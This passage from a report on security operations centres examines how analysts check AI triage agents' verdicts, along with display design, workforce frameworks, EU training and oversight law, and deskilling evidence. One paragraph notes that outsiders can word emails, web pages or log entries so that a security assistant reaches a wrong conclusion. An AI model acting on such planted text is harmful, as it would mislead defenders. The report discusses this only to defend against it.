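Most of the disagreement involved verdicts of "uncertain". The agent gave 40 of these, and analysts closed 26 as benign. Fifteen of the 26 involved a tunnelling service that gives outsiders access to a private machine. Analysts knew that students often set up such tunnels, but the agent had no source for this information. Closing these tickets was a sensible use of local knowledge, as long as none of the tunnels belonged to an attacker. Analysts also deleted the agent's statement of uncertainty from about a quarter of all tickets, so later readers will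 see a firmer conclusion than the agent reached.

Nobody independently checked whether the reused output was correct, and Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that analysts who had read the agent's reasoning could not judge its accuracy independently. The analysts may have learned when to trust the agent, or its reports may have looked so much like their own that they stopped reading closely. One heavy user's comment, "I don't work tickets without the Companion", is consistent with either explanation. The analysts did some checking, since they overrode the agent in some cases, but it is not known what share of its errors they found.

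Other analysts could settle the question with a blind review like the one suggested above for the phishing agent. Even a good result might not apply to junior staff, because the SOC's managers gave only more experienced analysts access, to reduce the risk of missed errors.

In a related project, Hahn and colleagues spent six months in the SOC of a multinational company, where two doctoral researchers developed language model tools with the staff. The 18 participants included analysts, managers and members of neighbouring security teams. Analysts treated the output as provisional and considered whether they could inspect it quickly, whether similar inputs gave similar results, and whether verifying it took more effort than it saved. An early version of the tool for writing log searches filled in generic or invented values because it could not take in the alert's data, so the researchers added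 a separate field for logs. Hahn and colleagues assessed usefulness and adoption, not accuracy, so their study also does not show how many errors analysts caught by being cautious.

*A Unified Framework for Human–AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* describes a trial in a simulated SOC of an "AI-Avatar", an assistant based on ChatGPT and trained over two years with event data and attack-and-defence exercises. The paper reports greater efficiency, less work for analysts and better decisions based on trust. These results may not carry over to a working SOC, and a lighter workload does not show that analysts catch the assistant's mistakes.

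### The cost of reading explanations

Reading an explanation makes a check take longer, which counts against checking under the checking rule. In Rajhans's experiment, participants took 4.5 seconds longer per alert with the "what if" display than with the written rationale. Over 1,000 alerts, that adds 75 minutes.

Raghvendra Singh, a doctoral student at the University at Buffalo, uses the term "explanation load" for the burden of interpreting the information AI tools attach to each case. He interviewed 32 professionals, including analysts and chief information security officers, according to the university's news story *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations*. AI tools had left them with fewer cases, but they had to interpret the confidence scores, evidence trails and explanations that came with each one. The university says AI wrote the story and staff edited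 it, so the details may be less reliable than those in a research paper. *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification with AI Under Infobesity* (Singh and Mulgund, 2025) presents the same idea, based on 12 interviews. Interviews can identify such a burden but cannot establish whether it outweighs the time saved on alerts.

The professionals in the Buffalo study also considered whether they could defend a decision to regulators, lawyers or auditors. Explanations and screenshots can therefore also serve as a record that justifies the decision. However, the need to justify decisions could also encourage over-reliance on the AI. Some organisations require formal documentation when staff override it. If accepting a verdict requires none, a tired analyst has an incentive to accept it regardless of the evidence. A SOC could remove this incentive by asking for the same short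 note on the evidence in both cases.

### What to put on the screen

The evidence is too limited to identify the best display, but it supports several design choices. The display should show the raw evidence next to the verdict, with a link to the original record and the search that found it. In the laptop example, the raw evidence is the program that opened the connection, the address it contacted and the time. Text written by a model should look different from data copied from a log, so that analysts do not mistake an address the model invented for a search result.

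The display should also list missing data. "No records retrieved from the laptop" would have shown the analyst that a benign verdict rested on network data alone. Hahn and colleagues similarly instruct their tool for investigating the causes of incidents to write "Not available in provided data" instead of guessing. Rajhans recommends showing evidence against the verdict and naming the tool's blind spots, such as a type of device absent from its training data.

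A tool's confidence score should be based on its record in the same SOC and worded neutrally. "Analysts checked 3,000 benign verdicts on this type of alert and found 12 wrong" is more useful than "high confidence", because an analyst can weigh an error rate of 0.4% against the time a check takes. If the SOC has no such record, leaving the score out is safer than showing one calibrated on another organisation's data.

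Both Rajhans and Rastogi et al. favour a short display that analysts can expand. This reduces reading time, but evidence that contradicts the verdict should be visible without a click, because a busy analyst may never expand the display. Training should also give analysts practice in weighing that evidence.

Before adopting a new display, a SOC can compare it with showing the verdict alone, using the same set of alerts, some with correct verdicts and some with wrong ones. The SOC should count how often analysts accept wrong verdicts and how often they reject correct ones, separately for malicious and benign verdicts. A single accuracy figure could make a display look successful when it only makes analysts agree with the verdicts more often.

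## Skills and training that frameworks and law require

Even when a display shows the right log entry next to a verdict, the analyst needs to understand the entry and have the authority to act on it. The skills people need depend on which tasks automated support leaves to them. Workforce frameworks cover these skills in broad terms, and European law requires some training but leaves most of its content to employers.

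### From tasks to skills

To check an agent's verdict against the logs, an analyst has to work out what the verdict means, decide which record would look different if it were false, and find that record. For the university laptop, that record shows which program opened the connection. The analyst needs to be able to read logs and also to look for entries that the agent left out.

This skill determines the chance that a check finds an error, which is r in the checking rule. A SOC can estimate r for an analyst by planting errors in a set of verdicts, but a short test gives only a rough estimate. Someone who finds 16 of 20 planted errors has an estimated r of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 94%. Such a result is useful for choosing what the analyst should practise, but it is too imprecise for ranking colleagues.

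Analysts also need to know which kinds of alert the tool tends to get wrong, whether it errs towards calling alerts malicious or benign, and which machines and records it cannot see. Learning its error patterns takes some statistics. UK Standards' *Evaluating AI-Generated Insights, Information and Resources*, an occupational standard that is not specific to security, expects people who evaluate AI output to understand error margins and confidence intervals. Without that knowledge, an analyst might take a short run of checks with no errors as proof that a tool is safe.

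Some errors come from missing local knowledge, as with the student tunnels in the university SOC. Somebody has to supply the missing facts and word them narrowly, because an instruction to treat all tunnels as harmless would also cover an attacker's tunnel. A safer instruction names the service and the group of machines, and sets a review date.

Whoever sets an AI tool's permissions decides which records it can read, which actions it can take and which of those actions need approval. The Social Cyber Institute's draft paper *AI Impacts on Cyber Security Workforces in the US, UK and Australia* (2026) argues that workforce planning must distinguish AI that assists analysts from AI that takes over part of their judgement. Each extra permission can move a tool from assisting analysts towards deciding for them, so the person granting permissions needs to understand the analysts' work as well as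 the software.

Permissions also limit the damage if an attacker influences the tool. Outsiders write some of the text in the emails, web pages and log entries that an assistant reads, and an attacker may be able to word that text to cause the assistant to produce a wrong conclusion. Analysts should know which inputs outsiders can write and check any conclusion based only on those inputs against records that an outsider could not easily alter.

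To override a tool, an operator needs to know how to reverse its action, such as by reconnecting a server it isolated, and must be allowed to do so without waiting for a manager. The operator then records the tool's verdict, the evidence they examined, their decision and their reasons. The SOC can use these records to calculate how often accepted verdicts later turned out to be wrong.

The table divides these skills among four roles. A detection engineer writes and adjusts the rules and instructions that detection tools follow, and an incident lead directs the response to an attack. In a small SOC, one person may do several of these jobs.

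| Role | Skill | Observable test |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Judges an output against the logs | Given verdicts that include planted errors, names the record that confirms or contradicts each one |
| Analyst | Knows error patterns and blind spots | Ranks 20 past alerts by how likely the tool was to misjudge them, and an assessor compares the ranking with the tool's actual errors |
| Analyst | Overrides a verdict | Escalates a wrongly cleared alert and closes a wrongly flagged one, in the time normally available |
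| Analyst | Records the decision | A colleague who reads only the note can state what the analyst decided, on what evidence and why |
| Detection engineer | Supplies local context | Writes an instruction about a harmless local practice, after which the tool clears ordinary examples but still escalates a malicious one that resembles them |
| Detection engineer | Sets permissions | On a test network, shows that the tool cannot carry out an action outside its permitted list |
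| Detection engineer | Measures error patterns | Calculates error rates by type of alert from a blind review, with a margin of error for each |
| Incident lead | Judges a proposed action | Before approving an isolation, states which services it would interrupt and how to undo it |
| Incident lead | Overrides an action in progress | On a test network, stops an automated response and restores a machine that it wrongly isolated |
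| Incident lead | Records who decided what | Reconstructs an incident from the records and separates the tool's actions from people's decisions |
| Manager | Sets the limits of autonomy | Uses measured error rates and costs to decide which verdicts the tool may close alone, and shows the calculation |
| Manager | Gives staff the authority to override | Staff on a night shift can all name who may switch the tool off, and give the same answer |

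These tests are proposals derived from the tasks, and each SOC would have to set its own pass marks. They can show whether people have a skill, but that alone does not show whether training improves it.

### How the NICE Framework is built

Researchers classified the eSentire analysts' queries using the NICE Framework, a catalogue that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) first published in 2017. NIST's *NICE Releases NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* presents it as a common language for describing cybersecurity work and what learners can do.

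The NICE Framework consists of short statements of three kinds. Task statements describe work, and knowledge and skill statements describe what a person needs to do it. A typical skill statement is "Skill in evaluating supplier trustworthiness". Work roles group statements into areas of responsibility, and one job can combine several roles. The compilation *NICE Framework v2.2.0 Protection & Defense (PD) Category* lists 205 statements for Defensive Cybersecurity, the work role closest to a SOC analyst's job, and 106 for Incident Response.

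The framework also has competency areas, each of which describes a learner's capabilities in one domain. In a poster, NIST (2025) lists 11 areas, including AI Security, and explains that people can use them alone or with work roles.

NIST changed the NICE Framework's description of AI Security during 2025. The version 2.0.0 description, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA has published online, covered protecting AI systems from attack, containing them and countering malicious uses of AI. In *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025), released on 3 December, AI Security covers understanding AI systems and using them "in a secure manner that maximizes AI's benefits while minimizing potential negative risks".

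The new description fits SOC work better, because analysts use AI tools more often than they build or protect them. But the label has become less informative, because a course in "AI Security" might now teach people to defend a model against tampering, to use an assistant safely, or both. A SOC has to check the syllabus to find out which.

Version 2.1.0 also gave the area its first list of statements:

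| Type of statement | In AI Security | Newly written for it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 70 | 31 |
| Skill | 20 | 7 |

Those seven were the only new skill statements in the release, so most of the area consists of statements the framework already had. This suggests that NIST regards AI security largely as an extension of existing security work.

Knowledge statements outnumber skill statements by 3.5 to 1. A written examination can test whether someone knows that a language model may invent an address, but testing whether they notice an invented address in a report requires an observed exercise. The area also has no task statements, so employers must decide which of the 90 statements matter to an analyst on shift and which to a detection engineer.

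NIST also plans to add AI-related tasks, knowledge and skills to existing work roles and to create new roles where needed. Its paper *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Cybersecurity Workforce*, written while the AI Security statements were out for public comment in 2025, sets out these changes, which would cover strategy and workforce planning, protecting AI systems, and using AI in security work.

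NIST did not carry out this plan in the next release. *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026), published on 28 April, has 70 new statements. Half belong to a new work role for supply chain risk, and the other half to the competency areas for cryptography and building security into software development. One sentence in the summary mentions an update to AI Security, but it appears to be left over from the previous release. Version 2.2.0 was still the newest in NIST's *Change Logs* when the agency updated that page on 21 May 2026. An employer who bases a SOC analyst's job description on the Defensive Cybersecurity role therefore has to consult the AI Security area separately.

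### Securing AI and using it for defence

Protecting an AI system from attack and using one to defend a network require different expertise. An engineer who protects a model's training data from tampering needs to understand machine learning in depth, while an analyst who reviews a triage agent's verdicts mainly needs to understand networks, logs and the agent's record of errors. The two kinds of expertise overlap where attackers try to influence a defensive tool.

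The US National Security Agency (NSA) separates them in two CyberAI programmes of study for colleges, launched in 2025. NIST's *Shaping the Future of the Cyber Workforce in the Age of AI* (2026), the slides of a webinar held in July, sets out the content of each. Both start with the same seven units on cybersecurity, programming, mathematics and AI, including one on AI governance, law and ethics. They then diverge:

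| | Security of AI | AI for cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Core units | Computer science foundations; advanced mathematics for AI; securing the AI lifecycle; machine learning algorithms; deep learning; adversarial learning | Basic networking; network defence; AI for security assessment |
| One optional unit | Model selection, evaluation and specification, or risk management of AI | Defensive applications of AI, or offensive applications of AI |
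| Institutions with a validated programme | 3 | 10 |

The programme in AI for cybersecurity is much closer to SOC work. Its designers intend it to complement an existing course in cyber defence or cyber operations, so students learn to read network evidence as well as use AI. The unit on defensive applications is optional, so a SOC that recruits from the programme should ask which option a graduate took. The designers list the six-month deadline for writing both programmes and the speed of change in AI among their main difficulties. They have revised the units after feedback from NSA experts and pilot colleges.

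The US defence department has its own Cyber Workforce Framework, which includes the military work roles for cyberspace effects and intelligence that NIST removed from NICE in March 2025. It also has complete work roles for AI. An AI adoption specialist supports the people who use AI tools, an AI innovation leader sets the organisation's plan for AI, and an AI risk and ethics specialist educates developers and assesses technical and social risks. All three must be able to explain AI concepts and terminology.

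Of these roles, the adoption specialist matters most to a SOC, because someone has to collect complaints about a tool, explain its limits and make sure its faults are fixed. A civilian SOC could give this work to a detection engineer instead of creating a new post.

The European Cybersecurity Skills Framework, which the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA published in 2022, has twelve role profiles, each with a mission, tasks, skills and knowledge. None is specifically about AI. The framework lists SOC analyst as an alternative title for the cyber incident responder, which gives European employers a common description of the analyst's work, but employers have to add their own requirements for skills in checking and overriding AI tools.

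NIST's Cyber AI Profile differs from all of these because it describes what an organisation should achieve, not what individuals should be able to do. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, preliminary draft, December 2025) applies NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework to three areas. "Secure" covers protecting AI systems, "Defend" covers using AI in cyber defence, and "Thwart" covers resilience to attacks that use AI.

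The draft has a table for each of the framework's six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. According to National Law Review, the tables propose a priority from 1 to 3 for each desired outcome and, under Defend, give examples of how AI could help achieve it. A manager could use the Defend entries to find where AI tools affect the SOC's work, then work out who checks the output at each point and which of the tests above each person needs to pass.

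Public comments on the draft closed on 30 January 2026. ExecutiveGov reported that NIST planned to publish a fuller version, the initial public draft, later in the year. The December text was meant to show the direction of the work and invite comments, so a SOC that builds a training programme around the draft's priorities may have to revise it later.

### What security staff say they need

ISC2, a membership body that certifies security professionals, surveyed 16,029 practitioners and decision-makers for its 2025 workforce study. In results that NIST presented at the July webinar, 59% said their organisation had critical or significant skills needs, up from 44% a year earlier. AI was the skill that respondents named most often as a need of their team:

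| Skill their team needs | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 41% |
| Cloud security | 36% |
| Risk assessment | 29% |
| Security analysis | 26% |
| Digital forensics and incident response | 22% |
| Security operations | 22% |
| Intrusion detection | 19% |

Social Cyber Institute also reports which AI skills respondents to the same study named as priorities. Using AI to detect and respond to threats came first at 42%, followed by using it in threat modelling and risk assessment at 39% and defending AI models from attack at 35%. Demand for skill in using AI therefore appears similar to demand for skill in securing it, and a training budget spent on only one would leave much of the stated need unmet.

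Respondents reported what their teams lacked, so the low figures for intrusion detection and security operations do not show that these skills matter less. A team may already have enough people who can read logs. Managers who respond to such surveys by moving training time from log analysis to AI may weaken the knowledge analysts need to catch a tool's mistakes.

ISC2's smaller AI Pulse Survey of 2026 asked more directly about working with AI, and 65% of respondents said they had spent more time over the past year deciding when to trust or act on AI recommendations, while 20% had spent less. In addition, 63% had spent more time reviewing or validating AI output, and 48% had spent less time on tasks without AI assistance. These answers suggest that judging AI output has become a larger part of the job.

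In the same survey, about 24% of respondents said their organisation often or very often expected them to act on AI security output without understanding where it came from, and another 40% said this happened sometimes. Half said a human decision-maker was held accountable when an action recommended by AI led to a bad outcome, while 10% did not know who, if anyone, was accountable.

Training analysts would do little about those expectations. An analyst may be able to trace a verdict to its evidence but have a manager who expects an answer in two minutes. The remedy is to change the time limit or the tool, which is why the skills table has separate tests for the manager's role.

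Respondents reported all these figures themselves and did not take a skills test. Spending more time deciding whether to trust a tool does not mean deciding better. ISC2 sells training and certificates, so it benefits from evidence of skills shortages. Its slides give no sample size for the Pulse Survey, so the margin of error is unknown.

In Britain, training appears not to have kept up with the use of AI tools. Social Cyber Institute cites a 2025 government study in which 53% of UK cyber security firms said their staff used AI tools in daily work, and 42% had given any staff AI training. If both figures describe the same set of firms, at least 11% had staff who used the tools without any training from their employer. The share could be much higher, because some firms may have trained staff who do not use AI. Employers explicitly asked for AI skills in only 1,335 of 32,370 advertisements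 for core cyber security jobs, about 4%. They may expect to teach these skills after hiring, or may not yet have rewritten their job descriptions.

### What European law requires

Three EU laws impose training or human oversight duties that can affect a SOC. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. NIS2 is a directive, which each member state puts into national law, on cybersecurity for organisations in important sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure. DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, has applied directly to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025.

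| Provision | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 (2024 wording) | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Take measures to ensure, as far as they can, that staff and others who operate AI for them have sufficient AI literacy |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk AI systems | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
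| NIS2, Articles 20 and 21 | Organisations the directive classes as essential or important | Train members of the management body, and include basic cyber hygiene and cybersecurity training among security measures |
| DORA, Articles 5 and 13 | Financial firms | Keep the management body's knowledge up to date through regular training, and make security awareness and resilience training compulsory for all staff |

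Under the AI Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work, so a company that buys a triage agent for its SOC is a deployer. Article 4 has applied since February 2025 and is not limited to high-risk systems. It prescribes no course or certificate, but employers must consider what their staff already know and the setting in which they will use the system. A general introduction to chatbots would therefore be weak preparation for an analyst who approves isolating a server.

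The 2024 wording of Article 4 may no longer be in force. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the duty on companies with a duty on the Commission and member states to encourage AI literacy. A regulation amending the AI Act followed in 2026, and employers should check its final wording of Article 4 before relying on the original text.

Article 14 lists what human overseers should be able to do, and the list closely resembles the skills above. Overseers should be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They should also remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

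Awareness is a modest requirement, since someone who has it may still be unable to find the log entry that contradicts an AI system's verdict. Article 26 of the EU AI Act goes further by requiring deployers to give overseers authority and support as well as training.

Most SOC tools probably fall outside these two articles, since both apply only to high-risk systems. The Act lists high-risk uses in an annex, and ordinary alert triage is not among them. The nearest entry covers safety components used in running critical infrastructure, including critical digital infrastructure. Under Recital 55, part of the explanatory text at the start of the Act, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. Recital 54 also excludes biometric systems used solely for cybersecurity and data protection measures from the high-risk category.

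The two recitals guide interpretation of specific entries in the annex and don't create a general exemption for cybersecurity tools. Because Recital 55 uses the word "solely", an operator can't simply rely on it for a tool that isolates machines but also controls a safety function in a power station. The annex separately covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour. A tool that scores employees to detect insider threats could fall under that entry, depending on its intended purpose, even though the security team runs it.

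*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the amending regulation postpones the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A SOC can still use Article 14 as a checklist, even if its tools never become subject to it.

NIS2 and DORA apply to an organisation's security as a whole, whether or not it uses AI. Under Article 20 of NIS2, members of the management body must take training that enables them to identify risks and assess security practices, and member states must encourage organisations to offer employees similar training regularly. The article does not mention the error rates of AI agents, but it would be reasonable for managers' training to cover them, because a manager who lets an agent close alerts by itself is accepting a security risk.

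Article 13 of DORA requires the complexity of training to match each person's function, which gives a financial SOC a stronger basis for specialised training. The article doesn't mention AI output, but an analyst who reviews automated verdicts arguably needs practice in judging them. Financial firms must also include outside technology providers in their training schemes where appropriate, so a bank that outsources the monitoring of its systems could ask for the provider's analysts to practise on the bank's own alerts and local context.

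## Keeping manual skill and a path for new analysts

Analysts who can find the log entry that contradicts a verdict usually learned how by working on routine alerts. For example, a beginner in tier 1 traces a suspicious connection to a harmless software update and closes the ticket. After a few hundred such tickets, the beginner knows what ordinary update traffic looks like, so a connection from PowerShell stands out.

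A tool that closes benign alerts removes most of this practice. In the hypothetical set of 10,000 alerts, it would close 9,410 and leave 590. Most of those 590 are also harmless, but they look more like attacks than the ones the tool closed. A beginner who sees only these gets a distorted picture of normal activity and has to start with the hard cases, which require the most experience to judge. *Why AI and Automation Do Not Equal Better Security*, a summary from the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs (NUPI), reports that analysts who work with systems like Norway's national intrusion detection network told a researcher they trust their "gut feeling" when they sift alerts.

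### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave operators with the rest, including taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires more skill than usual, but skills deteriorate when people don't use them. This also applies to supervisors, who can help only if they are still in practice.

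Knowledge of a process develops only through use and feedback on whether an action worked. People who learn it in a classroom without practical exercises understand and remember little. The operators of the early 1980s had controlled their plants by hand before they monitored automated systems. Bainbridge reported concern that these systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have.

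In a SOC, experienced analysts might therefore lose skills they no longer use, and new analysts might never acquire them. No published study appears to have measured either effect in security analysts. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to security work and warns that automation may remove the entry-level tasks that people train on, but its evidence comes from other fields, such as medicine.

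A SOC's ordinary records would not reveal the problem early. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that data on AI use is much better for studying how people apply existing skills than whether they are forming new ones. A junior analyst who accepts the AI's correct verdicts without understanding them closes tickets at least as fast as one who understands them.

### Whether juniors or experts gain more

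In a 2025 survey of security leaders by the research firm 451 Research, 72% said that senior staff benefit most from AI because they recognise its errors and can correct their prompts. The other 28% chose juniors, who can produce work with AI that they could not produce alone. Elektrine's *Security for AI is creating an expertise paradox*, which reposts the results, gives no sample size. Some of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed likewise thought only experts could reliably spot a model's errors. Vendors, by contrast, promoted early assistants as a way to improve junior analysts' work.

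Both groups of respondents could be right. In an invented example, a tool judges 95% of alerts correctly, while a junior analyst working without it judges 70% correctly and a senior 90%. When they use the tool, both accept all its correct verdicts, but the junior catches 20% of its errors and the senior 60%. The junior's accuracy rises 26 points to 96%, and the senior's rises 8 points to 98%. Over 1,000 alerts, however, the junior lets 40 errors through and the senior 20. A manager who looks only at the gain in accuracy would give the tool to juniors and might not notice that they catch fewer of its errors.

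### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI software that marks possible growths on the screen and switched on automatically on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the software was introduced.

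*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The percentages show how often doctors found at least one growth. The Polish study counted adenomas, which can become cancerous, and the Norwegian one counted polyps of 5 mm or more.

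| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In Poland, unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been. But the study was observational, and a national screening programme stopped at the same time, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking.

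*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that detection of advanced growths did not decline significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. Detection with AI was also lower than before AI arrived, though the difference was not statistically significant. Busier clinics or different patients could explain why both figures were low.

Three months is also a short time to lose skills built over an average of 27.6 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. If so, the doctors still had the skill but applied it less carefully, and extra practice alone might not help.

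The Norwegian trial found no clear loss. After adjustment for clustering, experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times those before it (interval 0.76 to 1.12). A moderate decline remains possible, but one as large as the Polish estimate looks unlikely in that group.

Less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. After they stopped using it, their results did not differ significantly from those at the start when the analysis allowed for differences between doctors, so there was no measurable sign that they had learned from it. The trial had no group that practised without AI throughout, so it cannot show whether they would have learned more that way. Some of these doctors also performed fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

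### Developers who learned with an assistant

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, tested how AI assistance affects learning in a randomised experiment published in 2026. The 52 participants were mostly junior software developers who used Python every week but did not know Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had 35 minutes to write two features with Trio, either by hand or with an AI assistant that could supply the correct code on request. They all then took a quiz without AI.

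The group with AI scored 50% on average, and the group without it scored 67% (p = 0.01). The largest gap was on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Quiz scores also varied with how people used the assistant. From screen recordings, Anthropic identified twelve people who relied on it to write or fix their code, in three patterns of use with average scores of 24% to 39%. Another twelve asked for explanations or asked conceptual questions, and their patterns averaged 65% to 86%. Seven of these asked only conceptual questions and averaged 65%, about the same as people who coded by hand. The participants chose their own approach, so the more able ones may have asked better questions. The quiz came minutes after the task, so it did not measure what they remembered a month later.

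Other studies report broadly similar results. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI help available, then without it again. Cheaper access led them to ask for help more often, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. This may be partly because people who were struggling were more likely to ask. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the programming site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. A pattern of practice that the study links to AI was associated with slower skill growth among most users, but not among those on the rosters of elite contests. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that metacognitive feedback, which draws people's attention to their own thinking, leads them to hand less of it over to an assistant.

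### What carries over to alert triage

The coding experiment is the closer parallel for new analysts, because debugging and finding a flaw in an automated verdict both require knowing what correct output looks like. The design of the tool probably matters too. The eSentire analysts often asked GPT-4 to explain commands, which resembles the kind of AI use associated with high quiz scores in the experiment. An agent that delivers a finished report makes it easier to hand over the whole task, as four developers in the experiment did. They relied wholly on the assistant and averaged 39% on the quiz.

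Skill loss could be worse in a SOC than in colonoscopy. A doctor using AI still examines the whole bowel, but an analyst has nothing to examine when a tool closes the alerts. The Polish doctors found an adenoma in about one examination in four, while a tier 1 analyst may go weeks without seeing a real attack and seldom learns about one that got through.

According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, aviation research suggests that automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. If the same is true of analysts, they would retain the ability to type a search query more easily than the ability to work out what an intruder did.

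Staff at a commercial SOC who were consulted for *Toss If Perishable* (Hahn, Cherry and colleagues, 2026) described almost the opposite. They observed that knowledge of particular tools fades but the ability to reason through an incident lasts. The accounts may differ because analysts who change employer keep using their judgement as they investigate with other tools, while pilots let the automation do part of the thinking.

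### The case for automating routine work

Routine triage may teach less than Bainbridge's argument implies. The university analysts described earlier spent much of their shift copying values between browser tabs. Many beginners also follow playbooks, which prescribe each step of an investigation. Hahn and colleagues report that playbooks leave little room for reasoning, and that analysts who never move beyond them tend to stagnate and burn out. Bainbridge noticed the same contradiction in plants that trained operators to follow instructions and then relied on them to think for themselves.

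Automation could replace this work with something better. Boughton and Reid surveyed 58 security professionals for *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in SOC Operations* (2025), and 84% said AI had reduced irrelevant alerts. Several described a shift from working through tickets to hunting for threats or analysing complex behaviour. *AI is revolutionizing cybersecurity*, by da Gama and Perucica, makes the same case and cites a study in which 88% of security teams reported significant time savings. Da Gama works for the security vendor Fortinet.

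This is reasonable evidence that automation improves the work of people who already know the job. Most of Boughton and Reid's respondents had over five years' experience, so they had learned the job before the tools came into wide use, and 57% had received no formal training in AI. Boughton and Reid recruited through professional networks, mainly LinkedIn, and excluded language models from the survey. They did not measure whether beginners learn faster.

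An opinion column from ISC2 (2026) predicts that new analysts will supervise models, validate their output and run simulations instead of filtering alerts. It acknowledges that this raises the standard for entry-level work and calls for structured apprenticeships and mentoring by senior staff. Validating model output is demanding work for a beginner. In ISC2's 2026 AI Pulse Survey of 856 professionals who use AI at work, 80% rated knowing when to override AI's decisions as very important.

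### Entry-level hiring in 2026

eSecurity Planet's *Cisco Report Shows How AI Agents Are Changing Cybersecurity Jobs* reports that demand for security roles in the G7 countries rose 9.5% in the six months to March 2026, and that job advertisements requiring AI skills doubled in a year. These figures do not separate junior from senior posts, so entry-level hiring could have fallen even as overall demand grew.

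Surveys give some grounds for concern about the path for new analysts. SANS reports that organisations are hiring experienced people to meet immediate needs instead of developing junior staff. The share of respondents citing unclear career progression as an obstacle to hiring rose from 9% to 32% in a year, and only 24% of organisations offer well-defined career paths. In ISACA's 2025 survey, 29% of enterprises trained staff from other fields to move into security, down from 41% a year earlier.

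Expectations about AI's impact on hiring are worse than the effects reported so far. MSP Channel's *The rise of AI in cybersecurity* reports that more than half of respondents to a 2025 ISC2 survey thought AI would reduce demand for junior staff, while 31% thought it might create new roles. But 44% said it had not yet affected their organisation's recruitment. None of these sources tracks entry-level vacancies over time, so the claim that AI has already shut new analysts out of the profession remains unproven.

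A SOC can work out for itself how many juniors it needs. If it loses two senior analysts a year and takes four years to train a replacement, it needs eight people in training at any time. If half of all trainees leave, on average after two years, it needs twelve. Hiring seniors from outside is slow. SANS reports that 55% of senior appointments take six months or longer.

### Ways to keep people in practice

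Several remedies would fit into ordinary SOC work, although the evidence for them is weak:

| Practice | How a SOC could do it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided shifts | Analysts triage part of the queue without the tool for half a shift every two weeks | No published test in a SOC |
| Judging first | Analysts record their own verdict and the log entry behind it before they see the tool's | No published test of whether it preserves analysts' skill |
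| Review of closed cases | Juniors rework alerts that the tool has closed, then discuss them with a senior analyst | No published test in a SOC |
| Tool-free scenarios | Trainees investigate a prepared incident without SOC software or a playbook | Tried with 25 students, with no comparison group |
| Feedback on one's own thinking | The assistant draws attention to how much the user is handing over | *Designing Against Deskilling* reports less offloading |

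Bainbridge proposed that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impractical. Half a shift every two weeks would take about 5% of an analyst's time. The tool can keep running in the background, and someone can compare its verdicts with the analyst's at the end so that the exercise doesn't cause an attack to be missed. Manual practice alone may not be enough, because doctors in the Polish study continued to work without AI on randomly chosen days, yet their unaided detection still fell. Feedback on each unaided decision might prevent such a decline, but that is a guess.

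Having juniors judge cases before the assistant helps takes less time because it can be limited to a sample. At the pace of the control group in Bono's phishing trial, ten reported emails would take about 23 minutes. Juniors could see the assistant's explanation only after they commit to an answer, which would also make it slightly less convenient to ask for help immediately. A supervisor could use the recorded answers to see what each junior finds difficult.

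Reviewing closed cases would restore the contact with ordinary activity that automation removes. But if 0.1% of benign verdicts are wrong, a junior who reworks 20 random cases a week will see only about one missed attack a year. The senior analyst should therefore add past attacks whose outcome is known, without telling the junior which ones they are.

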